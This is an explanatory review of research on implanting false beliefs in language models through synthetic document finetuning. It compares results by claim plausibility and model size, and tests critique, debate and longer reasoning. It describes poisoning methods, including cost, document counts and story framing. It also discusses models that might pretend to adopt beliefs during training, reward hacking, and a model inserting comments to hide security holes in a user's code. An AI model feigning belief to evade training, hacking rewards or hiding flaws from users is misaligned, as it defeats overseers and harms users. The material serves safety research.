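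In this experiment, larger and newer models were better at telling correct figures from wrong ones, but no better at weighing sources. When the outlet gave a wrong figure, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept an initially correct answer 58% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5. This fits the other evidence that capability helps a model resist claims in a prompt. It also suggests that models can become better at judging whether a claim is true without becoming better at judging its source.

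### Training a model to pretend

One intervention did stop the implanted belief from carrying over into normal use. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats instead of documents, with the assistant answering as if the false claim were true. In a system prompt at the top of each chat, they described the false story, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt and ran their usual tests, the model did not hold the false claim, for any class of claim.

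The instruction to pretend seems to have mattered more than the warning that the information was false. Chats with the warning alone reduced belief only in egregious claims. The format also mattered. An instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on Context Comparison, but it did not completely block the other beliefs.

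Slocum and colleagues think it likely that the model gave the false answers while playing a role, and that training therefore mostly changed whatever produces that role and left the model's ordinary, truthful answers alone. They infer this from the model's behaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests a related mechanism. Its experiments fine-tuned models to show an unwanted trait, using prompts that asked for the trait, and found that the trait then appeared less when the instruction was absent. The proposed reason is that the instruction already makes the model behave as the training examples require, so there is little pressure to change its general behaviour. In the toy formula Δz = η(1 − p), if a model would give the false answer with probability 0.05, each training step pushes it by 0.95η. If an instruction to pretend raises that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05η, one-nineteenth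 as strong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the long disclaimers also summarised the false story, which should have made the documents easier to predict, yet the plausible beliefs still took hold.

Either mechanism would matter for a model that can tell it is being trained. The researchers supplied the role in the experiment, but a model that recognised an attempt to change its beliefs and adopted a role unprompted might produce the expected text throughout training and keep its earlier beliefs outside the role. Recognising that a document is false doesn't make Llama 3.3 70B do this, or the disclaimers would have worked. A textbook page gives a model less of a role to play than a conversation does, which may be why the instruction was less effective in documents.

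An instruction can also succeed where training on documents fails. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave much more widely, and earlier researchers had limited the spread with prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable. The new study tried to do the same with SDF, training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. A model that absorbs a text may therefore not be guided by its message later, though the message here was a judgement about what is acceptable rather than a factual claim.

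### If newer models judged their training text

One objection is that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, is far behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models might detect fabricated text as they process it and learn less from it, and nobody has repeated the disclaimer and pretending experiments on them.

The evidence from newer models is indirect. Højmark and Scheurer, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, mostly used SDF on OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and also mention Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They report that models clearly learned the documents' content, judging by their answers to direct questions, but often failed to act on it. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes similar training on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but with documents that taught good character traits, which a model would have little reason to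 reject.

Better detection alone would not change the outcome, because Llama could already identify the documents as false when asked. Detection would also have to affect what the model learns, perhaps by leading it to treat a document as fiction. Such a model could resist even a plausible claim consistent with its knowledge, because it would be responding to signs of fabrication in the text. Tests of belief would also become harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues warn that an aware model might pretend to adopt a new belief, so a high belief rate could reflect either successful implanting or pretence.

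Such a model would still have to decide which synthetic documents to distrust. A contributor to *Alignment Pretraining Could Backfire*, an online discussion of the related practice of shaping a model's values with synthetic documents, doubts that models would single those documents out. The contributor argues that developers use synthetic text for many purposes and that no natural standard determines what belongs in a training corpus. The documents might also take effect early, before the model is aware enough to question them. A model that discounted all synthetic text would miss the true things developers teach with it. To reject only the false documents, it would need to know something that contradicts them, and it may not know any such thing if the claim is as narrow as the one about the toaster's thermostat.

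## The case that the claim's plausibility matters more than the model's size

A third view is that the claim's plausibility matters more than the model's size, because whether a model knows anything that contradicts a document depends on the claim as much as on the model. After the same training, a model may absorb one falsehood and resist another, depending on how far each conflicts with what it already believes. The warnings on training documents fit this pattern, as they weakened Llama 3.3 70B's belief in egregious claims but barely affected its belief in the others. If this view is right, whether stronger models resist false beliefs has no general answer, because it depends on the kind of belief.

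### Results by class of claim

Wang and colleagues compared after-cutoff, before-cutoff and egregious claims, with four claims in each class. On the easier tests, training worked for all three classes, with the trained models choosing the false option more often in MCQ Distinguish and giving more answers that fitted the false version in Open-Ended Belief. But in Context Comparison, where the model sees both accounts, belief was highest for after-cutoff claims, lower for before-cutoff claims and lowest for egregious ones.

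The claim that human reviewers always ignore code below certain comments, implanted for a separate experiment, had one of the lowest scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never chose the implanted version in Context Comparison. It still sometimes acted on the claim by adding such comments when a system prompt told it to hide security holes in a user's code.

Slocum and colleagues added the subtle class and found that the decline was very uneven. In practical tasks, critiques of text that supported the claim, and truth-probe readings, SDF mostly succeeded with subtle claims, and its clear failures were among the egregious ones. Subtle claims still contradict the model's knowledge. One says that concrete can heal its cracks using methane from the air, but methane makes up only about two parts per million of the atmosphere. Llama 3.3 70B very probably has that figure in its weights, yet fine-tuning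 still implanted the claim. A conflict that only appears on inspection seems to offer little protection unless the model inspects the claim.

The same researchers also stated the false claim in the system prompt of models that had already been through SDF. This slightly strengthened belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims but significantly weakened belief in egregious ones. They don't explain the drop, but stating the claim in the prompt may let the model compare it with everything else it knows.

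### False versions of surprising events

Claims about events after the model's training cutoff had the highest scores, but some of that belief existed before fine-tuning. In December 2024, a Jeju Air jet crashed at Muan airport in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. In the false version that Wang and colleagues implanted, the plane had landing gear trouble and landed safely. If a model's training text ends before that day, it contains no report of the flight, so the model has to rely on its general knowledge of aviation. Suppose it has learned that 999 in 1,000 flights with such trouble end without a death. It would then give the false version odds of 999 to 1 before any fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

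The same is true of many after-cutoff claims, because both teams had replaced surprising real events with tamer versions, such as one in which an executive survives a shooting. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from using a truth probe to screen facts for a different experiment. On a scale where 1 means the probe always ranks true statements above false ones and 0.5 is chance, the facts the untrained model knew scored 0.75 or more. The facts that scored 0.4 or less were all events after its cutoff.

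In the Jeju Air example, more world knowledge would make the false claim easier to believe, because a model that knew more about aviation would be more confident of a safe landing. If the researchers had invented a crash instead of hiding one, the claim would still have contradicted no report, but general knowledge would have made it less plausible. Their false claims about events after the training cutoff are both plausible and uncontradicted by any report, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

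### Predicting which claims take hold

The four classes reflect the researchers' own judgement. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried two measures of plausibility that came from the model, and checked how well each predicted the success of SDF across all 24 claims.

For the first, they asked the untrained model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but plausible) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted success only weakly. For the second, they gave the untrained model the MCQ Distinguish questions and averaged the log probability it assigned to the false option over the questions about each claim. This average predicted success well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, meaning the fitted curve accounted for about three-fifths of the variation in success between claims.

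The two measures may differ because the rating considers the claim on its own, while the multiple-choice question presents it alongside the true answer. It sounds more likely that Saudi Arabia was one of twelve bidders for a World Cup than that it was the only one, unless you remember that nobody else bid. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, whether the model knows the fact that the claim replaces matters more than how strange the claim sounds.

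The curve they fitted is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1 as a belief rate must. Its usual form is

rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where x is the logarithm of the false option's probability before training, b sets how steeply belief rises with x, and a shifts the whole curve. With invented values of a = 4 and b = 1, it gives the following predictions.

| Probability of the false option before training | x | Predicted belief rate after training |
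|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.7 | 96% |
| 10% | −2.3 | 85% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 35% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 5% |

On this curve, a model that assigns a probability of only 10% to a false claim before fine-tuning still adopts it most of the time. A further tenfold drop in plausibility lowers the adoption rate by 50 percentage points. A sigmoid would therefore explain why models adopted subtle claims nearly as often as plausible news, but egregious claims much less often.

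A relationship this strong across 24 claims is unlikely to be chance, but its strength is uncertain. If we treat the fit as an ordinary correlation, an r² of 0.6 from 24 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. Nine of the claims are egregious, and much of the fit might come from the gap between those nine and the rest. If so, the measure would be little help in predicting which of two subtle claims is easier to implant. After-cutoff claims that the model already favoured would also improve the fit, even if training had not changed the model's belief in them.

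The fit also compares claims within one model, so it can't show by itself that plausibility matters more than size. That conclusion also requires the experiments on size, in which larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Belief varied much more between claims than between model sizes. But this comparison depends on which claims and models the researchers chose, because no common scale relates a tenfold difference in size to the difference in plausibility between a false claim about a golfer's career and one about the law of gravity.

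The simplest account of training does not easily explain why prior probability matters. In the toy formula Δz = η(1 − p), even a very low prior delays training by only a hundred or so steps. Slocum and colleagues typically trained for about 5,000 steps, which should have been more than enough, yet egregious claims still lagged. A low prior is probably a sign of something that persists through training, such as the many related facts that fine-tuning leaves in place. If so, the view that plausibility matters most depends partly on the argument from contradictions.

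### How much text a claim needs

Implausible claims also take more training text to implant. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, the models scored high on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish for subtle and before-cutoff claims. Belief in egregious claims kept rising beyond 10,000, as did scores on Context Comparison.

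More documents also mean more training steps, so these results don't show whether implausible claims need more variety or just more training. The experiment that held the number of steps fixed suggests that variety matters for egregious claims. Training on 2,000 documents about twenty times each produced weaker belief in those claims than training on 40,000 documents once each. The choice made little difference for plausible claims.

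The extra text is easy to produce in practice, because a full set of 40,000 documents cost the researchers about $80 to generate. Some egregious claims may have failed because the researchers stopped training too early, which complicates the case for plausibility. Wang and colleagues found that belief rose with more documents in every model they tried. In Llama 3.3 70B, it also rose when they repeated the training or adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. Neither team reports a point at which further training on an egregious claim stops helping, so the failures establish a limit only for the amount of training used.

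### The same claim in a better story

Prior probability leaves about two-fifths of the variation unexplained, and some of that may depend on how the trainer presents the claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues implanted each of twelve false claims in Qwen3.6-27B using two different sets of questions and answers, rather than documents. Both sets asserted the same falsehood. To generate one set, they told a model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the claim and never to admit that it was false. To generate the other, they described a world in which the claim was true and what followed from it. They then removed these instructions and trained Qwen3.6-27B only on the questions and answers.

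After training on the answers based on a coherent world, most of the models represented the false version as more true than the real one, according to a truth probe. Training on the other set implanted the same claims less deeply, so prior plausibility can't explain the difference. Sutradhar and Roger similarly report that their models acted on a false claim more often when it was written as a narrative. A trainer can evidently make up for some of a claim's implausibility by placing it in a coherent story.

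When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the same model on wrong answers to maths problems, it also began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with mildly wrong solutions to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not test SDF, but if it has the same effect, an implausible implanted claim might be detectable from the model's misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

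A claim that contradicts nothing the model knows isn't always the easiest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger tested the same four classes of claim, supplying each claim in a slot in the prompt. On questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, their model used egregious, subtle and before-cutoff claims nearly as often as models trained on the same claim with SDF. With after-cutoff claims, it fell short of the SDF models on every test. It had no knowledge of the events, so it tended to cite the prompt as its source, which they counted as a failure. When the topic was familiar, it could present the falsehood as something it had always known. Existing knowledge can therefore help sustain a false belief by giving the model related facts to connect it to.

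### How knowledge changes a claim's plausibility

One objection to the third view is that a claim's plausibility to a model depends on the model's knowledge. A better-informed model may rate a claim as egregiously false when a weaker one rates it as only subtly false, and a still weaker one may have no knowledge that contradicts it.

Sutradhar and Roger's collection of subtle falsehoods includes the claim that Newton originally formulated his second law as F = ma in the *Principia* of 1687. A model whose knowledge of physics comes from school textbooks would probably accept this, because textbooks call F = ma Newton's second law. A model that also has knowledge of the history would reject it, because it contradicts the fact that Newton wrote about changes in motion and others later put the law into that form.

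A later training cutoff can also change a claim's class. The claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 contradicts nothing in Llama 3.3 70B's training text, which ends earlier. The training text of a model trained a year or two later probably includes reports that Indonesia became a full member that month. For the later model, the claim belongs in the before-cutoff class, even if that model reasons no better than the earlier one.

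A little direct evidence suggests that larger models start out more sceptical. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a truth probe measured less initial belief in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than in the 3-billion one for each of three false claims: 0.09 against 0.27 for the 450°F cake, 0.40 against 0.68 for arithmetic that varies by location, and 0.85 against 0.94 for a new dwarf planet. The probe is clearly crude, since no working language model should be 68% sure that arithmetic varies by location. The study also found that related statements with extreme starting probabilities moved more than those in the middle, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low prior makes a belief resist change.

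If knowledge does reclassify claims, all three views can be partly right. The protective view is right that knowledge lowers the plausibility of the claims it contradicts, and the opposing view is right that larger models learn more from the same text. In the sigmoid above, knowledge lowers x for some claims, while faster learning raises a for all of them. For example, suppose a = 4 for a small model and a = 5 for a larger one.

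| Kind of claim | Prior probability, small model | Prior probability, larger model | Belief rate, small model | Belief rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model knows anything against it | 10% | 10% | 85% | 94% |
| Only the larger model knows it is wrong | 10% | 1% | 85% | 60% |
| Both models know it is absurd | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 13% |

The larger model is easier to mislead about the first and third claims and harder to mislead about the second. Averaging over all three would hide this difference and could show no effect of size. The third row also helps interpret the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who used egregious claims to compare models of different capability. Even a small model has learned that gravity follows an inverse-square law, so a larger model's extra knowledge adds little resistance to the inverse-cube version, and one would expect susceptibility to stay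 flat or rise slightly with size.

On this account, knowledge protects a model mainly against claims that seem plausible to weaker models but that stronger ones can recognise as wrong. The shopping assistant's successor might be protected if it had learned from a regulator's list of recalled toasters that the rival's toasters weren't on it, but this wouldn't help against a story about a fault that no published source had discussed. A direct test would pick claims on which a small and a large model disagree before fine-tuning, then implant each claim in both.

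## Whether larger models reject implanted claims more readily

Two teams have trained models of different sizes on the same false claims and measured how firmly each model then believed them. Belief did not fall in any of these comparisons as the models grew larger or more capable. However, the teams did not select claims that only the stronger models already knew to be false.

### The published comparisons

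| Study | Models | False claims | Training text | Belief in larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Egregious only | Documents | Roughly constant |
| Wang and colleagues | A series of OpenAI's GPT models | Egregious only | Documents presented as chat replies | Flat or higher |
| Wang and colleagues | A family that differs only in size | Egregious only | Documents | Flat or higher |
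| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, from 1 to 72 billion parameters | Two before-cutoff, two subtle, two egregious | Documents | Flat on open questions, higher on the other two tests |
| Slocum and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series | Not broken down by class | Chats | Higher, and highest in GPT-4.1 itself |

The Claude series is more a comparison of capability than of size, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' parameter counts and the two 3.5 models belong to a later generation than Claude 3 Haiku. The cleanest of the five comparisons is the family whose models share an architecture and a training corpus and differ only in size. For that family and the GPT series, Wang and colleagues report flat or rising curves on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison, the two tests that present the true claim alongside the false one.

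Their GPT series is weaker evidence on whether ability protects a model against implanted claims, because the training damaged the models' general abilities, with large drops for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so the researchers presented each document as the reply to a one-word message. This format implanted the claims more strongly but also caused the damage.

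Slocum and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes. In their open-model families, scores on Open-Ended Belief were near the maximum in small models and remained there in larger ones. Scores on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison rose with size. They ran Qwen 3 both with and without extended reasoning before it answered.

In the GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family they tested, the largest model showed the strongest belief. They trained these models on invented conversations in which the assistant gives false answers, and such conversations resemble the tests much more than documents do. The larger model may simply have been better at learning to answer that way. However, in another model, training only on the assistant's replies implanted beliefs less well than training on both sides of the conversation. If OpenAI's service also trained only on the replies, GPT-4.1 reached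 its high scores through a weaker version of the method.

Du and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models gave in less often to false statements in a user's prompt. But in the same two families, larger models held implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Whatever helps a larger Llama or Gemma model resist a false statement in a conversation evidently does not give it the same advantage against fine-tuning.

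### Newer models and partial failures

The models in these comparisons came out between March 2024 and April 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Studies of newer models have tested individual models rather than a range of sizes from the same family. Apollo Research's work with gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for example, doesn't show whether smaller models of the same kind would have believed the synthetic documents more.

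Sutradhar and Roger report the result that looks most like growing resistance. They train a model to believe whatever claim appears in a slot in its prompt. After training on 4,000 false claims, Qwen3-8B presented new ones as its own knowledge about 76% of the time. The newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B agreed with about 90% of new claims after training on the same number, but it presented them as its own knowledge at most 20% of the time. In the other cases it named the prompt as its source, and the researchers conclude that it was mostly following the slot.

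Size may not be the reason, because the two models also belong to different generations and Alibaba trained them differently. A model can also name a claim's source without rejecting the claim. Still, one would expect this behaviour from a model that keeps better track of where its information came from.

Qwen3.6-27B usually named its source when a false claim was in the prompt, but it stated false claims as fact after ordinary fine-tuning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on twelve false claims, and it then asserted all twelve when answering questions it had not seen in training, although it had strongly preferred the truth beforehand. The training did not always replace the truth, however, since a truth probe still rated the true version of some claims higher.

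*Shallow Beliefs* reports another partial failure, in an attempt to use SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. The model applied that view in related tasks and defended it in debate, but an older association between reward hacking and bad behaviour apparently still governed what it learned from later training. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show that larger models resist more. It does show that a model can pass tests like those in the size comparisons while still being influenced by something it learned earlier. Those comparisons could therefore have missed a tendency for larger models to retain more of what SDF was supposed to replace.

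### What an average over claims can hide

The trend lines in the open-model comparison combine six claims from three classes, so a flat average could result from two opposite trends, as in this invented example with two claims in each class.

| Class | Belief rate, small model | Belief rate, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before-cutoff | 70% | 90% |
| Subtle | 60% | 75% |
| Egregious | 50% | 15% |
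| Average | 60% | 60% |

In this example, the large model adopts plausible falsehoods more easily than the small one and rejects most absurd ones, but the average is the same for both models. A more capable successor to the shopping assistant would therefore resist the claim that toasters explode at random but be more likely to adopt the claim about a faulty thermostat.

Belief stayed roughly constant in the Claude experiment, which is strong evidence against this particular pattern. The experiment used only egregious claims, so a fall in belief like the one from 50% to 15% would have been obvious. The GPT series and the family whose models differ only in size gave similar results.

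This doesn't rule out the pattern, because the egregious class combines four different claims. Belief in the new dwarf planet could have risen while belief in inverse-cube gravity fell. There may also have been little room for a stronger model to reject the inverse-cube law more often on Context Comparison, where Claude 3.5 Haiku already recognised it as false.

The experiment also included no subtle claims, the kind that knowledge may protect a model against most. If belief in each of the two subtle claims of Slocum and colleagues fell by 30 percentage points between the smallest and largest models, belief in the other four would have to rise by an average of 15 points to keep the six-claim average level. If belief in the two egregious claims stayed constant, as the average did in the Claude series, the two before-cutoff claims would have to rise by 30 points each, which is impossible if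 they started above 70%. On MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison the average rose, so the other claims would have had to rise even further. The Claude result may not carry over to other families, but together the experiments are compatible with some resistance to subtle claims hidden in the averages, though not much.

The small number of claims is a problem even without averaging across classes. Suppose the change in belief from the smallest model to the largest varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average over six claims is then 20/√6, or about 8 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either way. An observed average change of zero would be compatible with a true average fall of 20 points across all the claims that could have been tested. With four claims, the interval extends about 32 points either way. Repeating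 the experiment in four model families doesn't solve this, because the same six claims appear in each.

### Tests and training that may favour one size

Open-Ended Belief is a poor measure of the effect of model size when small models already score near the maximum. Two models that both agree with the false claim 97% of the time may differ greatly in how much training it took to implant that belief, or in how much more it would take to remove it.

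The other two tests have a different weakness, which is that small models may be bad at taking them. A model with a billion parameters may often fail to follow the two long accounts in Context Comparison and in effect guess. If a model handles the test competently in a fraction q of cases and guesses between two options in the rest, and if s is the share of competent answers that favour the false version, its measured belief rate is

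measured rate = q × s + (1 − q)/2.

A small model might answer competently only 30% of the time (q = 0.3), guess otherwise, and favour the falsehood in 90% of its competent answers (s = 90%). A large model might always answer competently (q = 1) and favour the falsehood 75% of the time (s = 75%). Their measured rates would be 62% and 75%, so the large model would appear to believe the claim more firmly, even though its competent answers favour the falsehood less often. Testing each model before fine-tuning would help to detect this problem, because a model that guesses would already score near 50%, while one that knows the truth and can follow the test would score much lower. The problem hardly affects the Claude series, because even its weakest model can read two accounts and compare them.

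The training settings might also have favoured larger models. Slocum and colleagues tuned their method on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which is near the top of the size range. Small models usually learn best at higher learning rates than large ones. If the team used the 70-billion-parameter model's settings throughout, they may have undertrained the small models, which would make the curves slope upwards even if size had no effect on belief.

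Tuning on Llama may also explain some of the differences between families. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning turned off, scored about 20% lower on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison. These families are newer than Llama 3, so the drop could instead be a small sign that better-trained models resist implanted claims. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. Otherwise, the researchers usually saw no large differences between families at similar sizes.

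LoRA probably works in the opposite direction, because at a fixed rank it trains a smaller share of parameters in a larger model. For a square weight matrix with d rows, an adapter of rank r trains 2rd parameters instead of d², a fraction of 2r/d. The researchers usually set r to 64, which makes the fraction about 6% for the main matrices of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where d is 2,048, and under 2% for those of the 70-billion-parameter model, where d is 8,192.

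Slocum and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters, which are very small, produced much weaker beliefs after one pass over the documents, although ten passes restored most of the effect. Wang and colleagues also found that adjusting every weight worked better than LoRA. If LoRA limited implanting in the large models, they are more susceptible than the curves suggest, which further weakens the case that size protects them.

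Comparing only final belief rates ignores how sceptical each model was before training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started out more sceptical than the 3-billion one. If larger models generally do, and end up equally convinced, then training has shifted their beliefs further.

### Size is not knowledge

All of these experiments vary a model's size or general capability, whereas the question is about its world knowledge, which usually increases with both. Google trained the smallest Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion, so the largest had both more capacity to store facts and more facts to learn. Even when all the models in a family are trained on the same corpus, the larger ones generally retain more of it.

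*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the stability of existing beliefs, not implanted ones, in 12 instruction-tuned models. Neither parameter count nor the number of layers consistently predicted stability. Among some of the smaller models, stability generally rose with size for beliefs about the locations of cities and the uses of medicines, but hardly at all for the definitions of words. Models with the same nominal number of parameters could differ substantially in stability.

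A size comparison therefore measures the combined effect of at least two things, faster learning and greater knowledge. A flat curve could mean that both effects are small or that both are large and cancel out. The combined effect matters most to someone who wants to know whether the next model will be harder to subvert, and results so far give no reason to expect that it will be. But how far one can trust the trend depends on which explanation is right. Two large effects that cancelled out in the models of 2024 might not do so in later ones, for instance if developers found a way to add knowledge without adding parameters.

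Part of the answer could come from a new analysis of existing models. For each model and claim, one would record x, the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the false option before training, and then fit

log-odds of belief after training = a + b × x + c × log N,

where N is the number of parameters. The coefficient c would show whether larger models are easier to convince of claims that they find equally implausible, and b would show how much implausibility protects. Slocum and colleagues related x to belief across their 24 claims without making it part of the size comparison. Measuring it for every model in the series needs no further fine-tuning. Six claims are too few to estimate b and c well, however, and the result would still be a correlation, since whatever made a model sceptical of a claim might also affect how it learns.

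### A test that would separate them

An experiment could instead control a model's knowledge. Researchers would start with several identical copies of a model and choose a false claim on a subject it has little knowledge of, such as that Roman concrete repairs its cracks with methane from the air. They would train one copy on true material about the chemistry of concrete and the composition of the atmosphere, from which the claim could be shown to be false. They would train another on the same amount of text about Roman building that has no bearing on the claim. All the copies would then go through the same SDF.

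The control copy should be trained on text about Roman building rather than an unrelated subject such as football, because Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest that familiarity with a subject may itself make a falsehood easier to implant. Another copy could be trained only on the direct statement that the concrete does not use methane. Comparing it with the copy trained on chemistry would show whether a model gets more protection from the particular fact that the claim replaces or, as the argument from contradictions requires, from a body of related facts.

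To avoid scores near the maximum, the researchers would vary the number of false documents and find how many it takes to bring the belief rate to 50%. They would then repeat this with a larger model. They might get results like these, which are invented.

| | Knows little about the subject | Knows the subject well |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3,000 documents | 6,000 documents |
| Large model | 1,500 documents | 3,000 documents |

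Here, more knowledge doubles the number of documents needed and larger size halves it. If knowledge had no effect, the two columns would be the same. An ordinary size comparison would set a small model that knows little against a large one that knows a lot. Both would need 3,000 documents, so neither size nor knowledge would seem to matter.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) suggests another way to control the dose. It continues training a pretrained model on paired true and false versions of the same facts, with a chosen share of false ones, for example 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. It measures belief by which version the model prefers as a continuation of the same prompt. The concrete experiment could use this method to find the share at which each copy starts to prefer the falsehood. Training on such a mixture is closer than SDF on false documents alone to the case where a model's training data includes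 both an attacker's documents and accurate ones.

Such an experiment would need many more than six claims. If the effect varied between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier illustration, estimating the average change to within 5 points would take about 60. These should not be hard to find, because Sutradhar and Roger generated a bank of 10,280 false claims in 31 fields, balanced across the four classes and each paired with a true counterpart. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 per claim for a full set of documents, so documents for 60 claims would cost about $5,000. Training and testing the many copies would cost more.

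A remaining difficulty is that the copies' newly learned chemistry might be more fragile than chemistry learned in pretraining, where the same facts appear many times in different settings. SDF might then overwrite the new knowledge easily, making knowledge look less protective than it is. The researchers could check this by testing the chemistry again after implanting the claim. If a copy still knew how little methane the air contains but believed that Roman concrete relies on it, its knowledge would have survived the training without protecting it from the false claim.

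## Whether implanted beliefs survive scrutiny, argument and further training

Knowledge that survives fine-tuning could still undo an implanted claim later if something led the model to compare the two, but this seems to be rare in ordinary use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used SDF to implant beliefs about what various authorities reward, without the web pages and document marker that usually make such beliefs less conspicuous. Without them, a model can identify the belief as implanted slightly more easily when asked. Even so, a search of every run found no clear case of a model doubting its implanted belief. Other researchers have tried to provoke doubt by warning models, arguing with them, giving them longer to reason and showing them contrary evidence.

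### Warnings, critiques and debates

Slocum and colleagues warned their SDF models, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that they had just learned something false. Outside the egregious class, the warning had little effect. Placing the question among as many as ten distracting clauses, which can defeat shallow fine-tuning, did not weaken the beliefs either.

Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a similar warning, which slightly lowered its scores on Context Comparison. When they instead told the model that it had just learned something true and should answer accordingly, its scores rose. A small drop after a warning may therefore reflect the model following a hint more than recovering what it knew before.

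A general warning also leaves the model to guess which of its beliefs is false, while the critique test gives it a specific answer to check. Slocum and colleagues showed the model an answer that assumed the implanted claim, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what exactly was wrong. This substantially reduced belief in the egregious claims, but on the others the models usually failed to find the error. The model that had learned the false result of the Kansas abortion vote raised a confused objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that had the same claim only in its prompt identified the error and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The test worked better when the researchers attributed the answer to another model than when they told the model it had written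 the answer itself.

In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, and the SDF models kept most of their beliefs in every class except the egregious one. But Claude's arguments were not always good. In the published Kansas debate, it began by asking how a 52–48 vote could have been a decisive victory, although the SDF model had never called it one.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues bears more directly on the argument from contradictions. They presented the models with facts about the outside world that were incompatible with each implanted claim. The models kept their beliefs, often replying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which let them accept the fact without giving up the claim. This is a problem for the protective view, because a model can be shown a contradicting fact and still not reject the claim. A better-informed model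 would have more such facts, but they would help only if it also became less likely to explain them away.

Translating the questions tests whether the model has merely learned to associate certain English phrases with certain answers. Slocum and colleagues put their open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English, and belief did not change. Wang and colleagues translated all their tests into several languages and found much the same. The implanted claim evidently doesn't depend on the wording of the documents.

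### Two laws of gravity in one model

Whether a model rejects the false inverse-cube law can depend on how the question is asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected it only when shown both the true and false accounts. Llama 3.3 70B used it when answering open questions but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. After fine-tuning, both models retained enough knowledge of the inverse-square law to recognise the truth, but they did not use that knowledge when solving physics problems.

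Fine-tuning may often add a second answer without removing the first. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar state, which it calls a "multi-verse" regime, in models further trained on updated facts. Such a model gives the new answer to an open question but may approve both the old and new answers when asked to check each separately.

How people use the model then determines whether the surviving knowledge protects them. Someone checking for false beliefs might show the model both accounts of gravity, but an engineer asking it to calculate an orbit would not. A customer who asks the shopping assistant for a toaster would probably get the false safety warning, even if the assistant would reject that warning when shown it next to the truth.

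### Thinking for longer

More reasoning could in principle have the same effect as a good critic, by giving the model time to recall what it knows. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Two were egregious, two subtle and two before-cutoff. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
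- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think as if for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of tokens, by cutting off long reasoning and preventing the model from ending short reasoning.

Each time, they also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether the claim contradicted other facts. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief on open questions, even for the egregious claims. Longer reasoning also did little on Context Comparison, where the model could reason about the true account. The researchers stopped extending the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself.

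The model switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones, so further reasoning sometimes strengthened the implanted belief. In one example about baking a cake, the model recalled the correct and commonly recommended temperature of 350°F, weighed it against the implanted 450°F, and chose 450°F.

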